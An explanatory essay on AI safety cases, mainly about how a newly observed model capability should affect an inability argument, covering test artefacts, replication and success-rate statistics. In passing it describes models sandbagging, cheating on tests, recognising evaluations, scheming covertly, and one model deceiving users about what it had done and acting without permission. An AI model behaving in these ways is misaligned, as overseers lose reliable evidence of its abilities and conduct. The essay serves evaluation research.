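# When a Newly Observed AI Capability Should Count in a Safety Case

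## Safety cases and what a new capability does to them

A safety case is a structured argument, with supporting evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Engineers write them for nuclear plants, aircraft and military equipment. Since about 2024, AI developers and governments have tried to adapt the method to frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. A developer usually writes the case before a major decision, such as whether to release a model. A reviewer looks for weaknesses in it before it goes to whoever makes the decision.

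Much of the argument in safety cases for AI models has so far rested on what the models cannot do, so an unexpected capability can weaken it. If a model completes a task that its developer had listed as beyond it, the developer has to work out whether the result is real and, if so, how much of the argument still holds.

### Origins and parts

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, trace the first formal safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Sectors such as energy and transport had traditionally relied on design rules, and a product that followed the rules counted as safe. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, write that people began to question this approach after a series of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, because the rules gave developers little reason to assess the safety of the whole system. A safety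 case requires the developer to argue that the system is safe, using whatever methods suit it. Reviewers assume the system is unsafe until the argument convinces them otherwise. Practitioners mostly think the method works, though Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence for it, and critics have long complained that a poor safety case gives false assurance.

Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues set out a framework for AI safety cases in *Safety Cases* (March 2024). The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) took up the subject the same year, using a definition from a Ministry of Defence standard. It admitted that nobody could yet write a full safety case for models much more advanced than those of the time. That has changed less than one might hope. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) calls safety cases an "aspirational north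 star" and says they are hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. Two months later, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* listed safety cases among the processes the company had introduced.

Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, build a safety case from claims, arguments and evidence. Claims are statements about the world, broad at the top of the case and narrow enough to check at the bottom. Evidence, such as test results, expert opinion or an outside review, supports the bottom claims. Arguments connect the levels, mainly through decomposition and substitution. Decomposition splits a claim into smaller claims that together cover it. Substitution replaces a claim that cannot be tested directly with a similar one that can. A developer could replace the claim that a model is poor at finding software vulnerabilities with the claim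 that it failed a particular set of vulnerability-finding exercises. Every substitution of this kind depends on a further claim that the exercises and test conditions resemble the real task and its conditions.

### Inability, control and trustworthiness

Clymer and colleagues explain the main kinds of argument with a robber and a diamond. The robber might be an infant who can't walk yet, in which case the diamond is safe wherever it lies. This is an inability argument: the system is safe because it cannot do the harmful thing in question, even with no safeguards at all. Or the robber might be perfectly able but in jail. That corresponds to a control argument, in which the developer allows that the model might do harm if left unrestricted and argues that monitoring, filters or isolation prevent it. Or the robber might be free, able and firmly law-abiding, which corresponds to a trustworthiness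 argument. The model could cause the harm but reliably does not. (They add a fourth kind, deference, in which people rely on the word of a credible AI adviser, and reserve it for much more powerful systems.)

They expect developers to work through these kinds of argument roughly in order as models improve. Inability is the easiest to argue and the first to stop working. They think tests for dangerous capabilities can give strong evidence of safety, but a model that could automate half of all cognitive work would probably have some of those capabilities.

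### The cyber template

Goemans and colleagues wrote out a full inability argument for cyberattacks. The model is hypothetical, but the reasoning is detailed enough to follow.

The safety case's main claim is that the model would pose no unacceptable cyber risk after release. It treats conventional attacks, which use known techniques, separately from novel ones, which nobody can list in advance. For novel attacks, the developer relies on monitoring after release and on protocols for revising the safety case and taking the model offline. For conventional attacks, the developer draws up risk models, each consisting of an attacker, a method and a target. In the worked example, a technical non-expert, such as a data analyst, has up to $1,000 and several weeks to spend, and uses the model to find and exploit vulnerabilities in critical national infrastructure such as the power or water supply.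 The developer claims that the model cannot raise this person to the level of the next attacker up, a "cybersecurity apprentice" with one to three years of professional experience. Uplift generally means how much better people do at a task with a model's help than without it, but here it counts only if it raises the attacker a whole tier.

The developer needs to test only the risk models that require the least sophisticated capabilities, because an AI model that is no help with these is unlikely to be much help with risk models that require more.

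Nobody will test a model by having it attack a real power grid, so the next level down consists of proxy tasks, which are concrete exercises where performance should track the ability in question. The template has two suites of capture-the-flag challenges, one for discovering vulnerabilities and one for exploiting them. In each challenge, the solver has to retrieve a string of characters from inside a target system, which makes grading automatic. Each suite has score thresholds that correspond to attackers of different skill levels, and ideally the developer sets them by observing people at each level attempt the tasks. The lowest-level claim is then something like "the model did not score above the apprentice baseline on the discovery suite."

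A low score means little if the testers didn't try hard. The template therefore includes a claim about elicitation, meaning the prompting, tools, training and computing time that testers use to bring out a model's best performance. The developer has to show that the testers made enough effort and that the model did not deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging.

Goemans and colleagues also identify defeaters in their safety case, which are reasons to doubt a claim or the evidence or reasoning behind it. One is that evaluators under commercial pressure may choose tasks the model does badly on. Another is that outsiders may find better elicitation techniques and not disclose them. Goemans and colleagues suggest conservative thresholds as a partial remedy for the second.

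### One unexpected success

Suppose the model now solves a hard challenge in the discovery suite that its developer expected it to fail. The thresholds apply to whole suites, so one more solved task may leave the score below the apprentice baseline. In that case, the bottom claim is still true as written.

The success is also a defeater for other parts of the case. If it came from a new prompt or a better tool, the earlier testing probably missed some of what the model can do, which casts doubt on every low score in the suite, including those on tasks the model still fails. The threshold may be wrong as well. Goemans and colleagues warn that total scores may not represent the full breadth of real-world ability, because skills interact and one very hard vulnerability could be worth more to an attacker than twenty easy ones. The success also shrinks what Clymer and colleagues call the margin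 of safety, the distance between what the model can do and what would be dangerous. They want developers to demonstrate a large margin because prompting and tools keep improving after release.

If the success, or several like it, takes the score over the threshold, the damage runs upwards through the case:

1. The claim that the model scored no higher than the apprentice baseline on the discovery suite is false.
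2. The claim that the model cannot raise a non-expert to apprentice level loses its support. This does not make it false. The template needs the proxy tasks to be good evidence in one direction only, so that a low score implies no danger. A high score need not imply danger, since real infrastructure may be much harder to attack than an exercise.
3. The two claims above it, that conventional attacks pose no unacceptable risk and that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk, need every claim beneath them. They lose their support too, and because reviewers presume a system unsafe, an unsupported claim is enough to sink the case.
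4. The harder risk models lose their cover. The developer had skipped them on the grounds that the model couldn't manage the easy ones, and now has to examine them directly.

Much of the safety case still holds, including the division into conventional and novel attacks, the choice of risk models, and the separate arguments about biological weapons or loss of control. The result on the exploitation suite also holds, provided the elicitation there was sound.

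The developer can first dispute the result. Perhaps the solution had leaked into the training data or the grader was faulty, which would make the success an artefact of the test rather than evidence of the capability. The developer can also argue that the apprentice baseline was too low. That may be right, but there is reason for suspicion when a developer raises a threshold just after an unwelcome score.

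If neither reply works, the inability argument for this risk model fails, and the developer usually turns to a control argument. The developer then has to show that the model's weights (the files that constitute the trained model) are secure, since anyone who steals them can run the model without safeguards. A red team, people whose job is to attack the system, must also have tried and failed to get harmful help past the filters and monitoring. A trustworthiness argument would need evidence of how the model behaves across a wide variety of situations, including attempts to talk it out of its refusals. The developer can also narrow the release, since a safety case holds only for its stated setting. A model that goes to a few vetted customers needs a different argument from one whose weights anybody can download.

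Clymer and colleagues observe that a developer can easily show that a model has a dangerous capability by demonstrating it, while showing that it lacks one requires ruling out abilities that testing failed to bring out. But by a demonstration they mean success on an array of proxy tasks, which is much stronger evidence than one solved challenge.

### What a model can do and what it tends to do

Capability here means what a model can do under some realistic setup, whether or not it tends to. Propensity is how often a model does something when nobody has asked for it. An inability argument concerns only capability, so a success that took heavy prompting and special tools still counts against the argument, even if the model would never attempt the task unasked. A trustworthiness argument depends on propensity instead.

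Two decisions at OpenAI in 2026 illustrate the difference. In August the company tightened its controls on Astra, an unreleased model, because of preliminary evidence that it might have critical cyber capability. In September it cancelled the release of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. A Wall Street Journal report, quoted in the thezvi newsletter's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, said this was because the model was more deceptive about what it had and hadn't done and pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission. Both reasons concern the model's behaviour, and a developer could establish them without finding any new capability.

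Recording a capability is also separate from responding to it. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two capability thresholds at which the company's policy requires stronger safeguards. A model at the High threshold must have them before deployment, and a model at the Critical threshold must also have them during development. Choosing those safeguards requires a further judgement. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal advisory group recommends them and the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation.

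A developer can also respond before it has established that a model has a capability. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that in August OpenAI had determined only that Astra *may* have critical cyber capabilities, and that it extended its monitoring to all use of the model with tools. The monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing it covers. Such overhead is a reason to separate recording a capability in the safety case from responding to it, because a developer who expects every entry to trigger burdensome measures has a motive to judge the evidence insufficient. With a provisional entry, a capability the case assumes to be present while testing continues, the developer can take precautions without having to treat the question as settled.

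### The objection from safety engineering

Some safety engineers don't much recognise their method in what AI researchers have made of it. Feakins and colleagues, of the University of York, complain chiefly that AI safety cases tend to justify a release after development is over. Safety engineers start a safety case when they start the design and keep updating it until they decommission the system. Feakins and colleagues point out that an aircraft is safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, not because the test planes didn't crash. They think an AI safety case should also cover things like the choice of training data, a running log of hazards, and the remaining risks that a named person has agreed to accept. Without these, it can become "paper safety", a document used to rubber-stamp a decision.

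Clymer and colleagues had proposed that outside experts write a "risk case" against each system, for regulators to read alongside the safety case. Feakins and colleagues object that the Ministry of Defence has already considered and rejected risk cases. They also find a fault in the construction of the cyber template. Its claim about novel attacks rests directly on the monitoring and the two protocols as evidence, with no argument for why that evidence is enough. This criticism seems right, and it matters because monitoring can reveal an attack under way but does not show that the model poses no unacceptable risk of one. Goemans and colleagues themselves list as a defeater the possibility that harm might occur before monitoring catches it.

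The complaint that safety cases focus on deployment is accurate, but it is less fair to call that focus an oversight. Goemans and colleagues openly limited their template to deployment decisions and included a procedure for revising it, and Buhl and colleagues mention that in some settings developers begin the case before they build the system. None of them appears to have replied to the criticism in print. OpenAI's September guidelines do address an earlier stage, training runs.

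The objection matters in practice when a new capability is observed. A case that rests only on the model having failed tests has no support left once the model passes one, while a case that also covers training choices and safeguards still has those to rely on. A capability may also first appear in the middle of training or months after release, when no deployment decision is due and nobody plans to revisit the case. The template's revision procedure could be used then, as could later proposals for dynamic safety cases, which developers would update as evidence came in. But Goemans and colleagues describe the procedure as a response to changed circumstances, such as new kinds of attack, and don't specify what test result should trigger it.

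The template also has no room for partial doubt, because its claims are binary. The paper acknowledges this and suggests attaching probabilities in future work. A single surprising success fits badly into a binary scheme because it is weak evidence that the model has the capability, but it may be enough to stop anyone relying on the claim that the model lacks it. That leaves the question of how much evidence it should take to change the argument.

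## Checking and repeating an observation

When a model does something its developer thought beyond it, the developer needs to know whether the success was real and, if so, how often it happens. It is better to check that the success was real before repeating the test, even though repeating it is usually easy, because a faulty test tends to go wrong in the same way every time. Suppose an automatic grader wrongly passes one failed attempt in a hundred. A model that cannot do the task at all then has a 63% chance of at least one "success" in 100 runs, and more false successes will accumulate as testers repeat the test.

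False successes like these are artefacts of the test. Some arise because the model saw the answers in training or because the grader is faulty. Others come from human help or from the software around the model. Models also sometimes cheat, as testers have found at AISI and at METR, a non-profit that measures the length of tasks models can complete.

### Leaked answers and faulty graders

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems that was for about 18 months a standard measure of how well models write software. Each problem comes from a real bug report in one of 12 open-source projects. The model gets the report and the code from before the bug was fixed, and must write its own fix without seeing the tests that will grade that fix. OpenAI built the set in 2024, after three experts reviewed each of 1,699 candidate problems. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier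 coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company later stopped reporting scores on it.

The best score had risen slowly, from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or from flaws in the test. It took the 138 problems that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 runs, and at least six software engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). The most common fault was that the tests required a detail missing from the problem description. In a problem from Pylint, a code-checking tool, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the bug report doesn't mention, so a model that fixes the bug without using that name fails. Other tests checked for more than the description covered. One problem came from a change that fixed three bugs, but its description covers only one, so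 models that fixed that bug correctly failed on the other two.

Faults like these make models look less capable than they are, and repeating the test does not reveal them. A correct Pylint fix that used a different function name from the one the tests expected would have failed 64 times out of 64.

Leaked answers have the opposite effect. OpenAI first noticed them when GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company had judged almost impossible. A model could pass one of these only by adding a parameter called `edit_only`, which the problem statement does not explicitly require. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that the parameter might have been added around version 4.1 of the software, a detail found in the project's release notes.

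To see how far the leak went, OpenAI had another model, GPT-5, question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every problem in the set. GPT-5 had 15 turns to try different approaches, while a judge model rated how much problem-specific information the models revealed. Because GPT-5 had the official answers, a second judge checked the most serious cases to make sure GPT-5 had not given too much away. All three models could reproduce parts of the original fixes or problem descriptions word for word, and Gemini needed only a problem's identification code to do so. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

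The 82 faulty problems make up about 16% of the set. If a model could pass none of them without inside knowledge, a score much above 84% would be a reason to suspect a leak. A leak is also the first thing to look for when a model passes even one task that nobody could pass from the instructions alone.

A leak doesn't prove that the model lacks the capability, since a model that remembers an answer might also have been able to work it out. Recall can also be a real capability, because an attacker who wants to exploit a known vulnerability gets the same help whether the model remembers the published method or works it out. But the developer can't infer from success on a leaked task that the model would succeed at similar tasks whose answers nobody has published.

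### Human help

In September 2026 Anthropic announced that agents running on its Claude models had discovered a previously unknown enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria. (Agents are AI systems that carry out long, multi-step tasks.) The system resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defence that biologists turned into a gene-editing tool. According to Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026), the agents had "only high-level direction from our scientists".

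The Czech news article *Claude prošel miliardy genetických záznamů a našel ve virech něco* (SMARTmania) describes a search from Anthropic's technical report. Nearly 950 agents spent 21 hours searching a database of 1.94 billion clusters of protein sequences for new reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. They narrowed about 3,500 candidates to 20. One agent read the DNA next to an unusual group of these enzymes and noticed a regularly spaced repeating pattern, though nobody had asked it to look for repeats. Other scientists already knew of the enzyme. Anthropic bases its claim to a discovery on the repeats and a partner gene beside them.

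Within days, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that he and his colleagues had been studying the same system for four years. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), a reprint from the New York Times, reports that he had used Claude for much of that work and had shared a draft of his dissertation and an unpublished manuscript with Claude. He had also analysed the experimental data that the agents later retrieved. He worried that Anthropic had trained later models on this material. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on any user transcripts and that its biology team had no access to them. Mestre conceded that he couldn't be sure, and NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* notes that nobody has established that Anthropic used his work.

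Human help could have entered here during the run itself or through training. For the run, Anthropic's scientists wrote the instructions and supplied five example enzymes. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model* reports the company's statement that they did nothing else apart from the laboratory experiments. Outsiders could easily check that from the full instructions and logs, but The Irish Times says that Anthropic didn't publish the precise prompts. Outsiders can hardly check at all whether human help entered through training.

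Anthropic repeated the search. SMARTmania reports that in ten further runs the agents found the same group of enzymes almost every time but never looked at the DNA beside them, so they missed the repeats in all ten. This is evidence against Mestre's suspicion, since a model that had learned from his manuscript where the repeats were might have been expected to look there. The evidence is weak, though, because a model may fail to recall something until it sees a cue. A better test would be to show the DNA to another developer's model, which could not have learned from Mestre's conversations with Claude. Even that test would be imperfect, because a company he had advised filed a patent covering these enzymes in 2023, and patent filings normally become public.

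How much human help matters depends on what the safety case claims. If an expert steered the model to its success, the result is little evidence of what the non-expert attacker in the cyber template could do. But for a risk model about a state laboratory, any realistic test would include expert guidance, because the laboratory would have its own experts.

If Mestre's account is right, it would also confirm the biology while weakening the claim about the model. A laboratory can verify that the repeats exist, but this would not show that Claude could find them unaided. Developers who announce capabilities by announcing discoveries tend to blur that difference, and so do their critics. Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* quotes a geneticist who finds the results interesting but preliminary because they don't show gene editing. That is a fair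 point about the enzyme, but it has almost no bearing on what the model can do.

### The surrounding software

Evaluators test a model through a harness, the software that passes information to the model, carries out its actions and manages its memory. Small differences between harnesses can change scores substantially.

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games that come without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for GPT-6 Astra on two harnesses. On the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes, and its best score was 62.7%. The Provider Adapter harness has memory features, designed by OpenAI for the model, that preserve its hidden reasoning from one step to the next and condense long conversations. Astra scored 99.9% on that harness.

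The harness mattered more than the amount of reasoning. On the Standard harness, Astra's scores ranged from 17.5% at low reasoning effort to 62.7% at the maximum, but they didn't rise steadily, since it scored 35.2% with reasoning turned off. On OpenAI's harness, the Provider Adapter, all six settings scored between 96.7% and 99.9%, and the runs were cheaper. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra with no reasoning on the Provider Adapter beat Astra with maximum reasoning on the Standard harness by 34 points.

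Many news reports compare Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% scored by an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. TNW admits that its launch coverage did too. But Sol's score came from the Standard harness, where Astra's best was 62.7%. On the same harness, the gain is 55 points, which is still very large, and the change of harness accounts for the other 37. OpenAI had already complained about the Standard harness. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the two settings were the retained reasoning and the condensed conversations. In one game on the public leaderboard, no frontier model got past the first level, but Sol solved all six levels on OpenAI's harness. OpenAI naturally prefers the higher numbers, but ARC Prize ran the later Astra tests itself and also found that the harness had a large effect.

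ARC Prize treats the Standard harness as the fair way to compare models from different companies. But an inability argument has to hold for any realistic setup, and customers can use the features that OpenAI built for its own model. The relevant score for an inability argument is therefore 99.9%, and using the lower one would be misleading.

ARC Prize also tried Astra with a harness that lets it write and run code. Astra built small programs for each game, including a maze solver and a tool to predict guards' movements. ARC Prize describes those results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, because the people who set the human baseline had no such tools. The distinction matters for a comparison with humans, but it doesn't help a developer argue that attackers would fail, because attackers have tools too.

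If a model unexpectedly succeeds at a task soon after the developer changes the test harness, older models may have had the same capability all along. The developer should then retest the models it has already released, because their safety cases may rely on low scores from the old harness.

### Grades of replication

Before repeating the run, testers should read the full record of the successful run and grade the result by hand. They should also search for public copies of the task and its answer, check whether the model had internet access, and list everything people did during the run. This may take a day or two but can save weeks of repeating a mistake.

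After that, the value of a repetition depends on what changes between the first test and the next.

| Repetition | What changes | What testers can rule out | What may still be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rerun | Nothing | A one-off accident, such as a crash or a misrecorded score | Leaked answers, a faulty grader, dependence on one setup |
| Rerun with changed prompts or tools | The wording, the harness or the tools | A hint in the original prompt, or a quirk of the software | Leaked answers, a faulty grader |
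| New tasks of the same kind | The problems and their answers | Memorised answers, a fault in one problem's grader | Human help or habits common to everything the team does |
| Independent replication | The team, and its setup or its tasks | Undisclosed help, and errors peculiar to the first team | Leaked answers or faulty graders, if the second team uses the same tasks |

A rerun repeats the same test on the same model with the same setup. Repeated successful reruns give a good estimate of the success rate (the share of attempts in which the model completes the task), but only for that task under those conditions. For example, GPT-5.2 might well pass the `edit_only` problem every time, but that would not establish its success rate on other problems.

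Changing the prompt or the tools takes little effort and often reveals more. Testers can remove any sentence that might have given away the answer, or swap one harness for another. If the model still succeeds, its success didn't depend on that detail. If it fails, the old prompt may have contained a hint, or the new one may simply be worse. Testers can usually tell which by going back to the original setup and reapplying the changes one at a time.

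New tasks are the best protection against leaked answers if they are unpublished and about as hard as the originals, but difficulty is hard to match. When a model solves the old problem and fails five new ones, its success may have been an artefact, or the new problems may be harder. Testers can partly distinguish these explanations by giving the old and new problems to people, or to other models whose abilities they already know.

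Independent replication means that a different team repeats the test with its own setup or tasks. This guards against the first team's motives as well as its mistakes, which matters when a developer is testing its own product. But an outside team often has less time and less access to the model than the developer, so its failure to reproduce a result is weaker evidence than a success would be. Replication also doesn't help if every team uses the same leaked problems. Ten laboratories that all ran the public SWE-bench Verified problems with the original grading tests would reach the same wrong conclusion.

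### How many runs

Suppose the success passes these checks, and testers rerun the task 20 times and get one success. The observed success rate is 5%, but the true rate could be very different. The standard way to express this uncertainty is an exact 95% confidence interval. Over repeated use, the method for calculating it produces intervals that contain the true rate at least 95% of the time.

The lower end is the success rate *p* at which the chance of at least one success in 20 runs is 2.5%. Solving 1 − (1 − *p*)²⁰ = 0.025 gives 0.13%. The upper end is the rate at which the chance of at most one success is 2.5%. Solving (1 − *p*)²⁰ + 20*p*(1 − *p*)¹⁹ = 0.025 gives 24.9%. One success in 20 runs is therefore consistent with a model that succeeds about once in 800 attempts and with one that succeeds about once in four.

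If every one of *n* attempts fails, testers can use 3/*n* as an approximate upper limit on the success rate, *p*. The chance of *n* failures in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. Twenty failures therefore give an upper limit of about 15% (more precisely, 13.9%), and 100 failures give about 3%. To exclude a success rate of 5% with 95% confidence, testers need 59 failures with no successes.

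| True success rate | Failures in a row needed to exclude it | Chance that 20 reruns show nothing | Chance of at least one success in 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 12% | Over 99.9% |
| 5% | 59 | 36% | 99.4% |
| 2% | 149 | 67% | 87% |
| 1% | 299 | 82% | 63% |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 98% | 10% |

The 2% row is the most difficult for a safety case. About two times in three, all 20 reruns will fail, and the testers may well conclude that the first success was a fluke. Yet someone who makes 100 independent attempts has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once. Whether anyone can make that many attempts depends on the task. A person looking for a flaw in downloaded software can try as many times as their resources allow and check each result privately, whereas someone attacking a bank's live network may set off an alarm within a few attempts.

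Anthropic repeated its enzyme search ten times and failed each time, but ten failures are still compatible with a success rate of up to about 26%. Even if the true rate were only 5%, someone who ran the whole search 50 times would have a 92% chance of finding the repeats at least once. Each search used over 210 million tokens (the chunks of text that models process), so 50 searches would be expensive, but a well-funded group could afford them.

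Testers should estimate the success rate only from runs they make after deciding to investigate, leaving out the original success. They noticed that run because it succeeded, and in a large enough set of tests something unlikely will usually happen. If a suite contains 200 tasks and the model has a 0.5% chance of solving each, there is a 63% chance that it will solve at least one. A tester who then reruns the solved task ten times, sees ten failures and reports one success in 11 has put the rate at about 9% instead of 0.5%. Testers should also set the number of runs in advance, because stopping at the first success inflates the estimate too.

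Fifty-nine runs are nothing much for a short coding task. Nobody would attempt that many repetitions of a trial with human participants.

### When runs are not independent

All of these figures assume that the runs are independent and have the same chance of success. Testers can break this assumption without noticing. If they set the model always to choose the most probable next word, it will give much the same answer each time, and 20 runs will provide little more evidence than one. A network fault that lasts all afternoon can spoil every run made in that time. Agents that share notes are not separate attempts either. The 950 agents in Anthropic's search worked together, with some supervising others, so they count as a single run.

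Tests often consist of several tasks with several runs on each, and runs on the same task tend to succeed or fail together. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the total number of runs by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the number of runs per task and *r* is the correlation between runs on the same task. For ten tasks with ten runs each and *r* = 0.5, the 100 runs provide about as much information as 18 independent runs. If all 100 fail, the upper limit on the average success rate is roughly one in six, rather than the 3% it would be if the runs were independent.

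The same caution applies to the attacker's 87%. An average success rate of 2% could mean that the model has a 2% chance against any system, or that it always breaks into one system in 50 and never into the rest. In the second case, 100 attempts on one well-defended system would all fail, while attempts on 100 systems chosen at random would still have an 87% chance of succeeding at least once. A patient attacker may also do better than the formula predicts, because the formula assumes independent attempts and people learn from their failures.

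### Why a real capability may fail to recur

A model with a real but low success rate may fail every rerun by chance. Suppose a developer initially thinks a success is equally likely to be an artefact that will never recur or the result of a real 2% success rate. After 20 failed reruns, the developer should still think there is about a 40% chance that the 2% rate is real. It would take 149 failures to bring that chance down to about 5%.

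An observation may also fail to recur because the elicitation was weaker. In the enzyme search, the agents missed the repeats in all ten searches, but SMARTmania reports that the most capable models spotted them in at least 90% of trials when testers showed them the DNA sequence. The models could almost always recognise the pattern, but no agent again decided to look in the right place, which a user could probably fix with one more sentence of instructions. Testers who counted the ten failures without reading the logs would have drawn the wrong conclusion. Finding the step at which each failed run went wrong is useful because a capability that depends on one lucky step becomes much more reliable once somebody knows what that step is.

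A second team can also accidentally weaken the elicitation. Anyone who used the Standard harness to check Astra's 99.9% would get 62.7% at best and might decide that OpenAI had exaggerated. Test software also changes over time. Epoch AI significantly upgraded its software for SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, so a score from before the upgrade isn't a fair check on one from after it.

The model itself may also have changed. Developers often update a model under the same name, and a version from the middle of training can differ considerably from the one customers get. Later training may have taught the model to refuse the task, or the developer may have added a filter that blocks the answer. A failed rerun would then be evidence about these safeguards rather than the underlying capability, and someone who stole the weights could remove many of them. The remedy is to save the exact version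 that produced the success, with its prompts, tools, settings and computing budget. Outside testers rarely have the weights, so they depend on the developer to keep that version available.

The hardest case is a model that recognises the test, which researchers call evaluation awareness. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), a paper by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, found that models often wrote in their reasoning that they were being evaluated, and that this awareness made them less likely to act covertly. That finding concerns propensity. In a capability test, the worry is that the model will deliberately underperform. But awareness can also make a model more cooperative. A model that would refuse to attack a real company may cooperate once it concludes that the target is a training exercise. Its success is still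 real, since a user could describe a real target as an exercise.

Testers can look for mentions of the test in the model's reasoning, but finding none proves little, because a model may not write down everything that affects its behaviour. They can make the task look more like ordinary use, for instance by replacing an obvious puzzle with real files and a plausible request. They can also train the model briefly on similar tasks. If its score then rises sharply, the model could probably do most of the task already. Rerunning the original test won't help, because a model that recognised it once will probably recognise it again.

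## Whether a capability must replicate before it counts

Checks and reruns can take from an afternoon to several months. In the meantime, the developer has to decide whether to count the capability, which here means entering it in the safety case as confirmed or assumed. The developer could count it after a single success or wait until someone repeats the result.

### Counting a single success

The argument against waiting has three steps:

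1. To claim that a model is unable to do something is to claim that it would fail in every realistic setup.
2. One valid success in a realistic setup contradicts that claim.
3. The developer must therefore change the claim at once.

If this is right, a capability doesn't have to replicate before it counts, because one success shows that the model has it, even if many later attempts fail.

Step 1 fits the wording of Clymer and colleagues' top-level claim, which covers "any realistic deployment setting". But safety cases also rest on narrower claims, and a single success refutes only some of them. One of their sample proxy tasks is to set up an account, unaided, on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. A model that does this once has refuted the claim that it can't. Another is to score above 50% on a set of questions about bioweapon development. One surprising right answer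 refutes the claim that a model can't do this only if it raises the score above 50%. The task suites in the cyber template work the same way.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett et al., 2026) examines Google DeepMind's argument that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm by covertly pursuing its own aims. DeepMind argued that such harm would require both top human-level stealth and situational awareness (roughly, a model's grasp of its own circumstances), and that the model lacked at least one of them. Because of that wording, a success on the awareness tests alone would not overturn the conclusion, as long as the claim about stealth held up.

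The reviewers thought the test results gave moderate support to the claim that the model does not *robustly* show such stealth on DeepMind's tasks, but only weak support to the claim that it *lacks* the stealth that would matter in deployment. A model may succeed once without doing so robustly, so a single success contradicts only the second claim, which is the one the safety argument needs. Barrett and colleagues recommend that such a safety case explain what observed behaviour would make it invalid. Developers who did that could settle much of the dispute about replication before anyone had a result to defend.

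### "Valid" and "realistic"

A success is valid if it isn't an artefact, and nobody knows whether it is one when it happens. Step 2 is true of valid successes, but the developer has a success that may not be valid, so it follows at most that the claim has some probability of being false.

People who would count the success at once can argue that testers can check its validity without repeating it. The template of Goemans and colleagues already calls for independent review of the results, to rule out material errors, and of the transcripts of individual runs. If a reviewer reads the log and finds a working attack on a program written last week, there is good reason to accept the result. Review catches most artefacts, but a remembered solution can look exactly like a reasoned one in the log, and then only a new task will expose it. Setting a new task is a form of replication, so sometimes a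 developer can't establish validity without replication.

Whether a test setup is realistic depends on the attacker. The data analyst in the cyber template has $1,000 and several weeks. A success that cost $50,000 in computing doesn't contradict a claim about what the model could do for that person, though it may well contradict a claim about a government. Goemans and colleagues vary the elicitation effort from limited for unsophisticated attackers to state-of-the-art for the most capable. They also admit that governments may hold private collections of vulnerabilities that no tester can match. A well-funded attacker may therefore have more resources than the test provided, although critics of a surprising result usually complain that the test provided too many.

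A setup can also become realistic later. Buhl and colleagues sketch a safety case that allows for a year of expected improvement in prompting and in the software around the model. The developer must replace the safety case once that allowance runs out. Under such a safety case, a success with an experimental tool should count if customers are likely to have something similar within the year.

Step 3 is the weakest. If a success undermines a claim, the developer can no longer rely on that claim but doesn't have to assert the opposite. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026), a paper on what test results can support, labels claims as supported, defeated or unresolved and keeps the numerical estimate alongside the label. A success that has passed the obvious checks but that nobody has repeated makes an inability claim unresolved. The paper correctly warns that a successful local study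 doesn't prove general capability, but this doesn't justify keeping the word "cannot" in the safety case, because an unresolved claim supports the argument that depends on it no better than a defeated one does.

If a model is already in use, a newly observed capability should count at once, without waiting for replication. Clymer and colleagues want regulators to revoke a system's certification immediately if evidence emerges that invalidates its safety case. If the model is still in the laboratory, taking a few days to check the result does little harm, provided nobody decides whether to release the model in the meantime.

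### The argument for waiting

Developers run many tests. If a developer runs 40 independent tests for capabilities that its model lacks, and each has a 5% chance of a false positive, it should expect two false positives per model, with an 87% chance of at least one. If every positive result counts, the developers who test most thoroughly will have the most false entries in their safety cases, which gives them a reason to test less.

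Rerunning a test doesn't remove false alarms caused by leaked answers or faulty graders. A long list of false alarms may mean that the developer needs better tests, which a replication rule wouldn't supply.

Needless safeguards also do harm, much of it to people who have no part in the dispute. If a developer wrongly counts a cyber capability, its filters may block hospital staff who are looking for flaws in their own software. Biologists may wait weeks for access to a model that was never dangerous. An entry needn't trigger any of these safeguards, but the pressure to act on it will be strong, because a developer that recorded a dangerous capability and did nothing would look negligent.

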